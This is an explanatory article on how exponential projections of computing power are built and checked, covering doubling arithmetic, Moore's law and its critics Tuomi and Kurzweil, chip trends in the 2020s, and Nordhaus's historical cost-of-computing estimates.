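# Projections of exponential growth in computing power and information density: their data, methods and critics

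## How a growth projection is built and checked

Projections of exponential growth in computing take the historical record of some quantity, such as the number of components on a chip or the calculations a dollar buys, and extend its past rate of doubling into the future. The best known, Moore's law, goes back to a 1965 article on the rising number of components per chip. Its author, Gordon Moore, was then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Other researchers have since drawn similar curves for the price of a calculation from the nineteenth century onward, the work a computer does per unit of electricity, the data the world stores and the chips that AI companies run. Forecasters use such curves to predict when future events will happen, including the arrival of machines as capable as the human brain.

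The general method is trend extrapolation. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) describe two steps, fitting a curve to past data and then extending it. They note that success depends on picking a suitable curve. In computing, it also depends on choosing a measure, collecting data from very different machines and correcting prices before fitting the curve, and on turning the extended curve into a date or a claim afterward.

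### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

y = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

T is the doubling time. Many sources give an annual growth rate g instead, and this formula converts it:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so 58% is 0.58. For growth of 58% a year, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.58 is 0.457, so the doubling time T is about 1.52 years, or 18 months. The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works only for slow growth, and here it would give about 14 months.

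A doubling time of T years converts to an annual growth rate of g = 2^(1/T) − 1. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a trend of AI capabilities doubling every 7 months, which is growth of 228% a year, more than a tripling. Each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

Small differences in the doubling time T compound into very large differences in the projected result. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi's critical history of the claims people have attached to Moore's name, compares doubling times of one year and three years over forty years. At the end, a chip on the faster path would hold about 100 million times as many transistors as a chip on the slower one.

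| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 107 million-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 1.05 million-fold |
| 36 months | 26% | 10-fold | 10,300-fold |

Popular accounts of Moore's law often mix up doubling times of 18 and 24 months, a difference that changes a forty-year projection by a factor of a hundred.

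Percentages also need care, because the same trend can be expressed as several different ones. If speed per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows by about 58% a year. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), uses logarithmic growth rates, ln(1 + g), which would give 46% for the same trend. The price of a given speed falls by 37% a year, since 1/1.58 is 0.63.

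Tuomi's own paper contains an error of this kind. To test the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months, Tuomi took yearly price falls of 20 to 30 percent from studies available around 1990 and converted them into halving times of 45 and 32 months. Those are the doubling times for *growth* of 20 and 30 percent a year. The halving time for a yearly fall of d is ln 2 / −ln(1 − d), which gives 37 and 23 months. The 18-month claim still fails for that period. But for desktop computers in 1994–1999, Tuomi reports a fall of 41 percent a year and a halving time of 24 months. If the 41 percent is an ordinary percentage, the price halved in about 16 months, faster than the claim Tuomi was rejecting.

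### Logarithmic charts and the shapes of growth

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks almost flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to read. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Moore's 1965 chart used powers of two, so each notch upward doubles the number of components. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that 3 on this axis stands for 8 components and 13 for 8,192.

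Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives log y = log y₀ + (t/T) × log 2, a straight line with slope (log 2)/T. A straight line on a logarithmic axis therefore means a constant growth rate, a rule that Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) emphasizes. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The logarithmic axis also makes the data look closer to the line. On a chart that spans twelve powers of ten, a machine that misses the line by a factor of two appears only 2.5 percent of the chart's height away from it.

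Growth that is not exponential appears as a curve on a logarithmic scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes kinds of growth with short equations for how fast a quantity A changes. The paper is about AI systems that improve AI, but the mathematics is general.

- Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA: the amount added per unit of time is a fixed share k of what is already there.
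- Superexponential growth is faster, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. On a logarithmic chart it curves upward. One form, the double exponential, follows dA/dt = A log A. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially itself, though A stays finite at every date. Another form, hyperbolic growth, follows dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, and the equation sends A to infinity at a definite date. Ord expects any real process to leave such a curve before then.
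- Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. It starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at the ceiling K. On a logarithmic chart it begins as a straight line and bends over to flat.

The logistic curve causes forecasters the most trouble, because its early part looks just like an exponential. Dividing Ord's equation by the quantity A gives a relative growth rate of k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A reaches one-sixteenth of K, only four doublings remain, but the growth rate has dropped by just 6 percent, which scattered data would easily hide.

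A curve that fits past data better does not always give a better forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fitted an exponential to the length of tasks that models could complete over time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that, within the paper's own model, the S-curve matched the past better than an exponential did. When both curves are extended to 2029, METR's keeps getting steeper, while the S-curve soon flattens. AI capabilities had shown no such flattening by December 2026.

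Older data do not necessarily follow a plain exponential. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six long series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and statistically rejected a plain exponential in all six.

### Choosing what to count

"Computing power" can mean several things, and people often quote a doubling time for one of them as if it held for another.

| Quantity | What it counts | Typical unit |
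|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Transistors and other parts on one chip | A plain count |
| Speed | Operations one machine performs per second | MIPS or FLOP/s |
| Speed per dollar (price-performance) | Speed that a dollar buys, usually after inflation | FLOP/s per dollar |
| Speed per watt | Operations per unit of energy | Operations per joule |
| Total installed capacity | Speed of all machines in use, added up | FLOP/s |
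| Total stored information | Data on all media in use | Bytes |
| Information density | Bits per unit of area, volume or mass | Bits per square inch |

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, and it depends on the precision of the numbers. Areal density is the amount of information per unit of surface.

The speed of each machine, speed per dollar and total capacity can change separately. Speed per dollar rises when prices fall, even if no machine gets faster. Total capacity rises when people buy more machines. If the speed of each machine and the number of machines both double every two years, total capacity doubles every year.

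Tuomi traces how Moore's count of components came to be treated as a claim about the processing power of a chip, then about computing power in general, then about the price of that power. Each step needs an additional assumption. Processing power also depends on what the components do and how quickly, and the power of a whole computer depends on its memory, connections and software as well. Price depends on the market too. Nordhaus found that these measures diverge: between 1982 and 2001, computer performance grew 18 percent a year faster than the 18-month version of Moore's law implied.

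Many of the measures have informal laws of their own. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) lists several, including doubling times of one year for the areal density of magnetic disks, 21 months for home internet speeds and four years for the cost of a chip factory. The paper suggests that exponentials are so common because engineers tend to set each new target as a percentage gain on the last result, and n steps of m percent multiply performance by (1 + m/100)^n. This explains the shape of the curve while the targets are met, but doesn't predict when one will be missed.

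### Collecting data from unlike machines

A long record of computing power has to compare machines that did different jobs. Early calculators could only add, whereas one test suite in Nordhaus's study includes nuclear physics simulations. Researchers therefore chain measures together, using addition speed for the oldest machines and standard test programs for the newest.

Even a single measure can change its meaning over time. MIPS is the processor's clock rate divided by the clock cycles per instruction, and then by a million. It doesn't measure how much each instruction does. Tuomi illustrates this with instructions that handle one bit and others that handle a thousand.

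Researchers can also choose how to date each data point. Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip, which belongs in 1976 if the date is when buyers could first get one, and perhaps in 1983 if it is when manufacturers shipped the most, presumably at the lowest cost. Most charts of Moore's law do not specify which date they use, and a researcher who can move points by seven years can make many irregular trends look straight.

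The choice of machines matters in a similar way. A record series includes only machines that beat all earlier ones, so it tracks the best machines, and the typical machine may be far below them.

### Correcting the prices

Measuring speed per dollar requires a price, and adjusting that price for inflation is easier than adjusting it for changes in the product. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) describes two desktop computers that each sold for $1,200, one in 2004 and the other in 2010. The first might have had 1 gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte hard drive, and the second 8 gigabytes of memory and a 700-gigabyte hard drive. An index that recorded no price change would miss this improvement.

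A quality-adjusted price corrects for improvements in the product. The Bureau's statisticians estimated how much each feature adds to a computer's price using a hedonic model, a regression of the prices of 2,022 desktop computers on their features. The model estimated that a gigabyte of memory adds $25.77. If a $1,000 computer gains 1.5 gigabytes and still costs $1,000, the buyer gets $38.66 of extra memory, and the index records a price fall of 3.86 percent.

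The older matched-model method follows the price of one unchanged configuration over time, and its results can differ greatly from those of a hedonic model. Tuomi cites work by Cole and colleagues, who estimated that computer processor prices fell 19.2 percent a year between 1972 and 1984 using a hedonic model, but 8.5 percent a year using matched models. Prices halve in a little over three years at the first rate and in almost eight at the second. Official methods also keep changing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) announced a further correction to the bureau's microprocessor prices, starting with the data for January 2024.

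Nordhaus instead used a performance-based price, which is the cost of carrying out a standard set of computing tasks on any machine. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) notes that this approach works across every kind of computing platform but ignores storage and the movement of data in and out, which make up most of the cost of some systems.

The two approaches give very different results. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by 50 to 58 percent a year, depending on the period, against roughly 30 percent in official indexes for personal computers. One reason, according to Nordhaus, is that the official models valued components and contained no direct measure of performance. Another is that a computer does much more than compute. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor. The other $591 paid for drives, ports,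 software, assembly and other items, and their prices probably fell more slowly. The performance-based price is the better guide for projecting computing power, but it would be a poor guide to what households pay for computers.

### From a fitted line to a date

Forecasters usually take logarithms of the data, fit a straight line by regression and calculate the doubling time, T, from the slope. They can then easily extend the line to find the date when it reaches a given target. The time to reach the target is T multiplied by the number of doublings between the present level and the target. A target a million times the present level is about 20 doublings away, so it would be reached in about 30 years if T is 18 months and about 40 years if T is 24 months.

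Errors in the target matter less, though they are not negligible. Tuomi writes that misjudging the physical limits of chips by an order of magnitude would shift the date by "at most a few months", but a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or five years at an 18-month doubling time.

### Four questions for any projection

1. What did its author count? A doubling time for components per chip is no evidence about speed per dollar until somebody has measured speed per dollar.
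2. Where did the data come from? Measurements, manufacturers' specifications and guesses about machines long gone can all look alike as dots on a chart. It also matters who chose the machines and how they assigned the dates and prices.
3. Which curve did the author fit, and how far did they extend it? Ten years of extrapolation from fifty years of data is a much smaller bet than the reverse.
4. What scrutiny has it received? Peer review is a start, and open data lets other people redo the sums. Nordhaus's paper had both, with three anonymous referees and a public spreadsheet. Independent re-analysis goes further, as does a back-test, in which a researcher makes the forecast from early data only and compares it with what happened next. Errors that critics have found belong here too, and some take only a ruler to find. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, a letter to the magazine *Physics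 Today*, pointed out that a chart in an earlier issue had a slope that meant doubling every 26 months, while its caption described a doubling every 18.

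## Moore's law and the count of components on a chip

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In the early 1960s an integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon carrying several electronic components, was so expensive that hardly anyone but the military bought one. In a public conversation transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore recalled that he wanted to convince other customers that integrated circuits would become cheaper.

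### The 1965 forecast

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from the cost of making one component. A simple chip and its package cost about the same however many components the chip carries, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But each added component can also fail, which lowers the yield, the share of finished chips that work. Past some point, the discarded chips cost more than the extra components save. The cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate number of components.

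A simplified model shows what moves that point. Suppose a chip costs C to make and has n components, each of which works with probability p regardless of the others. The cost per component on a working chip is then

C / (n × pⁿ)

which is lowest at n = −1 / ln p. In round numbers, if one component in 50 fails, the cheapest chip has 50 components, and if one in 1,000 fails, it has 1,000. Halving the failure rate doubles the best size. Sceptics used the same kind of sum against integrated circuits. In the 2005 conversation in Microprocessor Report, Moore recalled them starting from transistors of which only 20 percent worked, so that a circuit of eight would work about once in 400,000 tries. Moore could see in his own laboratory that defects were becoming rarer.

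The 1965 article has cost curves for 1962 and 1965. Tuomi puts their low points at about 10 and 50 components. Moore expected the low point to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, with each costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

The component counts on these curves take longer than a year to double. They rise from 10 to 50 in three years, doubling every 15.5 months, and from 50 to 1,000 in five years, doubling every 14 months. The yearly rate came from a second chart, on which Moore drew a line through only five points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's origin, he first drew the line in an internal Fairchild paper.

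Moore did not name the five devices, and nobody else named them for half a century. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts*, worked out which devices they probably were from a sheet of Moore's notepaper that a colleague had kept since the 1960s. EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices* lists their component counts and those of two later chips on the same sheet.

| Year (approximate) | Fairchild device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
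|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register (probable) | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, a one-bit memory | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decimal counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | 4-bit shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Array of 32 logic gates | 264 (estimate) | 256 |

The fit is very good, though all seven devices came from one company and the first is not an integrated circuit. The last two postdate the article, but they are weaker confirmation than they look, because Moore had asked for the set in 1967 to illustrate the trend in a talk and so had a reason to pick chips near the line. According to Tuomi, Moore wrote in 1979 that the industry had fallen short of the line between 1965 and 1968.

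Ten more doublings from 64 components give 65,536, so Moore forecast 65,000 components on the cheapest chip of 1975. Microprocessor Report (2004) complained that the article's numbers are inconsistent, because yearly doubling from 50 components should give 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, not Moore's 1,000 and 65,000. Moore probably used two baselines. The 50 and the 1,000 come from the cost curves, while the 65,000 comes from the line through the devices, which passes through 64 in 1965. Moore recalled extending the count from about 60 to about 60,000.

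Moore also checked that the forecast was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, were already an inch or more across. Engineering effort could raise yields without new research. This check is much of why it was reasonable to forecast ten years ahead from six years of data, though Moore did not expect the forecast to be precise.

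### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, analyzed the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Sixteen yearly doublings since 1959 give a factor of about 65,000, which he split into three parts.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device advances | about 100 | 6.6 |
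| Together | about 64,000 | 16 |

Moore took the first two factors from trend lines through data on chip areas and line widths. He calculated the third, which he also called "circuit and device cleverness", as what remained after dividing 65,000 by 640. He attributed it to better use of the chip's surface, with less room taken up by wiring and the insulation between components.

The remainder depends on the total, and Tuomi found a problem with the total. The most advanced chip on Moore's 1975 chart was a charge-coupled device, a memory that stores bits as packets of electric charge, with a capacity of 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. An ordinary memory chip of the same year, with a transistor and a capacitor for each of its 16,384 bits, also had about 32,000. Moore largely conceded the point in the 2005 conversation in Microprocessor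 Report, saying that the first decade had brought nine doublings instead of the ten he forecast. An error of a factor of two is still remarkably small for a thousandfold extrapolation. But these were the most complex chips of 1975, and the forecast had been about chips with the lowest cost per component.

Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer at the old rates. He thought cleverer design had little left to contribute, because the cells of a charge-coupled memory were already packed with almost no wasted space. He expected it to yield one last factor of four. Without further gains from design, he suggested, the number of components on a chip might double every two years by the end of the decade.

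Moore's own figures imply a slightly faster pace. Larger chips and finer lines had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 20.6 months. Moore said in 2005 that the actual pace since 1975 had been closer to 21 months than to 24. This is his own assessment of his law, but it suggests that splitting the trend into its causes was a better method than drawing a line through the totals. The five points behind the 1965 line could not have shown that one of the factors in the growth was about to run out.

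In the revision, Moore also forecast several million components on a chip within ten years. By the industry's slump of 1984–85, Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip. If each bit took a transistor and a capacitor, the chip had about two million components, at the low end of the forecast. Charge-coupled memories, on which Moore had based his argument, failed in the market because faint radioactivity in the packaging corrupted their data.

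### How the claim moved

Moore himself was the first to change the law's meaning. In 1965 he counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available. Tuomi found that by 1979 Moore was labelling the curve a limit, and that most of the Intel chips on his chart had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the curve showed. Firms could build bigger chips than they could find a use for. A large chip tended to suit only one machine, so its design cost was spread over few sales. Memory chips and microprocessors avoided this problem because many customers could use them.

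Other changes to the law were smaller. Laws explains that the chip designs dominant by the mid-1970s did not need resistors, so people began to count transistors instead of all components, which Moore had counted. Some writers restated the law as transistors per square inch, which leaves out the contribution of larger chips. Moore estimated that larger chips contributed a factor of 20 in the first 16 years.

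The figure of 18 months seems to have come from Intel's marketing. Dave House, a former Intel manager, gave this explanation while hosting the 2005 event, and Moore, who was beside him, agreed. House said that doubling the number of transistors every two years did not help sell processors, but it allowed performance to double about every 18 months, so Intel promoted that number. Customers then repeated it as a claim about transistors. Moore had told a similar story in 2000, when he also protested, as Tuomi quotes him, "I never said 18 months." In 2004, Microprocessor Report had offered a different origin, that people took the midpoint between 12 and 24 months. House's version is more credible, since he had worked at Intel and Moore had independently said much the same.

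The 18-month figure reportedly came from a colleague at Intel who combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor runs through per second. Tuomi objects that clock frequencies rose only about fourfold in the first decade of desktop computers, too slowly to turn 24 months into 18. But that rise was fast enough, since fourfold in ten years is 0.2 doublings a year, which added to the 0.5 from transistors makes 0.7, or one doubling every 17 months. The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that twice as many transistors do twice as much in each clock cycle. In Tuomi's data, the speed of Intel processors in MIPS doubled only about every three years.

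Tuomi also found that, between 1997 and 2000, Bill Gates applied the 18-month doubling to processing power, Al Gore applied it to computing power in general, and the economist Robert Gordon applied it to the price of computing power.

### Tuomi's measurements and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi concluded in 2002 that Moore's law had no end in sight because "It never was valid". Tuomi tested the versions of the law in circulation by fitting trends to Intel's published specifications and collecting economists' price studies. The price halving times below are calculated from the yearly percentage falls in those studies, because Tuomi's own conversions contain the error described in the previous section.

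| Measure | Period | Time to double (or for prices, to halve) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | First decade from 1971 | 22 months |
| | After the 80386 of the 1980s | 33 months |
| | Pentium to Pentium II, 1990s | 54 months |
| Speed of Intel processors (MIPS) | 1971 to about 1990 | About 36 months |
| Quality-adjusted price of desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 42 months |
| | 1989–1994 | 20 months |
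| | 1994–1999 | 16 months |
| Same, by a different method | 1995–2000 | 45 months |
| Price of memory chips | 1974–1979 | 16 months |
| | 1980–1985 | 18 months |
| | 1986–1996 | About 40 months |
| Price of microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 19 months |

The table is evidence against a single steady rate of growth, and especially against the claim that transistor counts double every 18 months. At that rate, the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 would have grown to about 1.5 billion by 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million.

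The two-year version is much more accurate. It predicts 52 million transistors for 2000, when the actual count was 42 million. Growth from 2,250 to 42 million in 29 years means a doubling every 24.5 months. The counts come from Tuomi's own data, and this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law was never valid.

The individual stretches show slower growth than the whole period, over which the count doubles about every two years, partly because of which chips Tuomi included. The fits use every processor that Intel sold, including low-cost and mobile variants, whereas Moore in 1975 was tracking only the most complex chips. The Pentium II alone came in 18 versions, and each new version with an unchanged transistor count lowers the trend. The counts also grew unevenly, with sudden jumps. Intel had put some cache memory, a small fast store, on the processor since the 80486, but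 any additional cache sat on separate chips. In 1998 Intel moved this second cache onto the processor too, which took the Celeron from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months. All the added transistors were memory, which packs far more densely than the rest of a processor. Tuomi is right that this makes the count a poor guide to processing power, but Moore's law is about the number of components, including those used for memory.

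The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil answered Tuomi in 2003. His two main figures for chips were a transistor count that had doubled 13 times in 26 years, or once every 24 months, and an average transistor price that had halved 22 times in 34 years, or once every 18.5 months. The two also argued over Kurzweil's century-long chart of computing.

Kurzweil and Tuomi hardly disagree about how fast transistor counts have grown. Kurzweil gives a doubling time of 24 months and Tuomi's end points give 24.5, which both rule out 18 months. They differ over whether a trend with long slow stretches and sudden jumps should be called a law. These irregularities average out over a thirty-year forecast but could easily outweigh the trend in a five-year one.

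The price figures mostly measure different things. A desktop computer includes more than chips, so its price can halve every 42 months while transistors get cheaper much faster. Memory chips are a better comparison because they use about one transistor per bit. Chaining together the three periods in Tuomi's data gives about 11 halvings in 22 years, or one every two years, against Kurzweil's 18.5 months. These two figures do conflict, though some of the difference may come from the periods covered, since Kurzweil's is 12 years longer. Tuomi's figures also show that memory prices halved every 16 to 18 months until 1985. The 18-month version of Moore's law was therefore roughly true of memory prices when people began to repeat it, but not for the decade that followed.

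A comparison by Microprocessor Report covers the longest span. It started from 50 transistors in 1965 and projected the count for 2004 at the three popular rates. Doubling every year gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months gives 3.3 billion, and every 24 months gives 37 million. Intel's chips that year had between 125 million and 592 million. None of the three projections matches, but Moore didn't forecast any of them, because he changed the rate in 1975. He later counted nine doublings in the first decade. Those nine, plus one every two years after that, give 593 million transistors. Intel's largest chip of 2004, the Itanium 2, had 592 million. Such a close match is luck, and the Itanium 2, at $4,226, was not a minimum-cost chip.

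### Why the trend held

A popular explanation is that Moore's law came true because chip companies believed in the rate and planned for it. Microprocessor Report compares the law to the Moon landing, which also had a deadline. In the 2005 conversation, Moore gave a more economic explanation. Each generation of chips is cheaper to make than the last, so a company that falls a generation behind has both a worse product and higher costs. Everyone in the industry knows this and tries to keep pace with the predicted rate.

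Events in the memory business support this. In the late 1970s several American firms tried to use next-generation techniques in their 64-kilobit chips and fell behind schedule. Previously the whole industry might have waited for them, but Japanese companies upgraded an older design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 the Japanese companies held about three-quarters of world sales of these chips.

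The belief can explain the steadiness of the pace better than its speed. No target could have kept components doubling every year once the waste space on the chip was gone. The industry's planners also departed from the slogan. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a consensus forecast by experts from across the industry, defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but, as Tuomi points out, assumed a doubling every three years in its near-term forecasts for microprocessors. In 2005, Moore doubted that the industry would look very different if he had never drawn the curve, and thought that somebody else would have drawn it.

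Tuomi puts more weight on markets. Chipmakers repeatedly produced more than customers wanted, until new products raised demand, first the pocket calculator, then the personal computer, then the web. They also set prices in anticipation of lower costs. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, who later co-founded Intel, priced Fairchild's chips well below what they cost to make because he expected costs to fall soon. On this account the curve depended on people continually inventing new uses for chips, which can't be predicted from transistor counts.

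The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in 1971. The research effort itself grew roughly exponentially, doubling about once a decade. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, as their calculation assumes, then by the 2010s a workforce the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years to achieve a doubling that took two.

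The historical trend comes from a period when companies kept raising their spending on research and new factories. A factory cost about $2 billion in 2002 and $3 billion in 2005, according to Tuomi and Moore, though larger wafers lowered the cost per square inch of silicon. Projecting the same slope for another twenty years assumes that companies will keep increasing their spending at a similar rate and will find it worthwhile. A plain trend line omits that assumption, so it can't be used to predict when investors would change their minds.

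Forecasts that allowed for a slowdown were not necessarily more accurate. Dave Epstein, an adviser to Microprocessor Report, proposed that the doubling time was 12 months in 1970 and lengthens by six months every decade. Starting from the Pentium 4 of 2000, his rule gives about 10 billion transistors on a chip in 2024, a tenth of the number on the largest processors by then.

### Chips in the 2020s

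Fortune (2024) reported that Moore's law, strictly speaking, no longer held, because transistors were nearing atomic size and the number on a chip had stopped doubling every two years. Companies were getting more performance from chips by other means, such as better software and designs specialized for AI.

Whether the largest processors have kept up with a doubling every two years depends on whether a chip means a single piece of silicon or a whole package. Nvidia's Blackwell processor for AI, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, close to the 214 billion that doubling every two years from 2,250 in 1971 would give. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each with 104 billion transistors, so a single piece is about one doubling behind. Nvidia joined two because each was already about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. Growth in chip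 size, the first of the three factors in Moore's 1975 analysis, has therefore reached a limit for a single piece of silicon. Moore had mentioned the option of joining smaller pieces in 1965.

The shrinking of components has slowed too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometer" process in late 2025. TSMC says the process is a little over 15 percent denser than the version of its 3-nanometer process that entered production two years earlier. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double. Designers can still fit more transistors in a package by adding silicon, but the cost then rises with the number of transistors.

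Moore started with the cost per component. Chipmakers don't publish wafer prices, so outsiders can only estimate the cost of a transistor, but smaller density gains have left much less room for wafer prices to rise. When density doubled with each generation, a wafer could cost 50 percent more and a transistor would still be 25 percent cheaper. If density rises by only 15 percent, a 15 percent increase in the wafer price cancels the saving. The number of transistors in the biggest processors is still close to the line Moore drew in 1975, but the falling cost he forecast in 1965 is much less certain.

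## Nordhaus's cost of computing since the nineteenth century

William Nordhaus studied how the cost of a given amount of calculation has changed since clerks did it by hand. This is a broader subject than Moore's law, which covers chips and has a record beginning in 1959. Nordhaus published the results in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2007, with data on 253 calculating devices. Earlier drafts, titled *The Progress of Computing*, had data on 107 devices (Nordhaus 2001) and 187 devices (Nordhaus 2002). Some later writers quote the drafts, whose figures differ from the paper's.

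### Putting clerks and computers on one scale

The unit of speed is a person with a pencil. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. For early machines, Nordhaus used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec that needs only a few facts about each one:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

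The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is a rough measure of the information each operation handles. Memory and word length (the size of the numbers the machine works with) are both measured in bits. A five-digit number is 16.6 bits, and a clerk who keeps one digit in mind has 3.3 bits of memory. The clerk's numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 and the average time is (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds, so the clerk's power is 1.0, as it should be.

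The formula ignores most of what a modern computer does, so later machines need other measures. For the 1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also used an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who had recorded how often real scientific and commercial programs used each kind of operation. For more recent machines he used standard test programs, first Dhrystone and then the SPEC suites, which an industry consortium maintains.

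Two measures of computing speed can be linked through a machine that has a score on both. The main reference machine is the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s that is conventionally rated at 1 MIPS. Nordhaus put it at about 150 million times the speed of hand calculation. The 2002 draft rates a 1.7-gigahertz Dell at 2,760 times the VAX, so on the 2007 scale the Dell is 2,760 × 150 million, or about 410 billion, times as fast as hand calculation.

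To calculate the cost of computing, Nordhaus counted 20 percent of each machine's purchase price as a yearly expense, half for interest and half for depreciation, and spread this over 2,000 hours of use. He then added operating costs, divided by the machine's speed and corrected for inflation with the GDP price index. He also divided by wages instead of the price index, which gives the cost in hours of work.

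The appendix to the 2002 draft gives enough detail to follow the cost calculation for individual machines. The Burroughs Model 9, an adding machine of 1905, cost $359, or $5,630 in 1996 dollars. Spreading 20 percent of that price over 2,000 hours gives a capital cost of 56 cents an hour, and operating costs bring the total to $3.22. A clerk without a machine cost $2.17 an hour. The machine made the clerk 6.7 times as fast, so the same calculation cost about 4.5 times as much without it.

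| | By hand, 1890 | Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | ENIAC, 1946 | Dell, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (hand = 1) | 1 | 6.7 | 40,000 | 75 billion |
| Purchase price, 1996 dollars | 1 | 5,630 | 3.3 million | 998 |
| Cost per hour, 1996 dollars | 2.17 | 3.22 | 346 | 0.27 |
| Cost of one second at the VAX's speed, 1996 dollars | 16,400 | 3,620 | 65 | 0.000000027 |

On the draft's scale, matching the VAX takes 27 million clerks, whose wages come to $16,400 a second. ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, was 40,000 times as fast as a clerk but cost 160 times as much per hour, so its calculations were only about 250 times cheaper. The cost of a calculation falls by a factor of 600 billion from the clerk to the Dell.

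The Dell has 75 billion times the computing power of a clerk in this table but 410 billion times on the 2007 scale. Between the two versions, Nordhaus lowered the rating of hand calculation by a factor of 5.5 relative to the VAX. The change must come from how he linked the clerk to later machines, not from assuming a slower clerk, since the draft allowed 10 seconds for an addition and two minutes for a multiplication. A revision this large shows that the rating of hand calculation is uncertain.

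### The results and the wartime break

The paper's main table compares hand calculation in 1850 with the computers of 2006. Speed rose 2.05 trillion-fold, computing per dollar 7.1 trillion-fold and computing per hour of wages 73 trillion-fold. The last figure is the largest because wages rose about ten times as much as prices. The abstract has a range of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, but over 156 years the difference barely affects the growth rate.

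Almost all of this growth came after the start of the Second World War. Nordhaus tested which year best marks a change in trend and got 1944, though the neighboring years fit nearly as well. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of the price of computing and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The paper gives logarithmic rates, and the table below also shows them as ordinary growth rates and doubling times.

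| Period | Price fall per year (logarithmic) | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 11 months |
| From 1995 | 60.8% | 84% | 14 months |

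The pre-war rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Growth slowed between two faster periods, but the dates of the slowdown depend on the method. The 2002 draft shows ordinary growth of 67 and 59 percent a year in the 1940s and 1950s, about 30 percent in both the 1960s and 1970s, and 70 and 80 percent in the 1980s and 1990s. In the 2007 regression, the slowest decade is 1975–1985. Nordhaus could not determine when or why growth slowed and left the question open.

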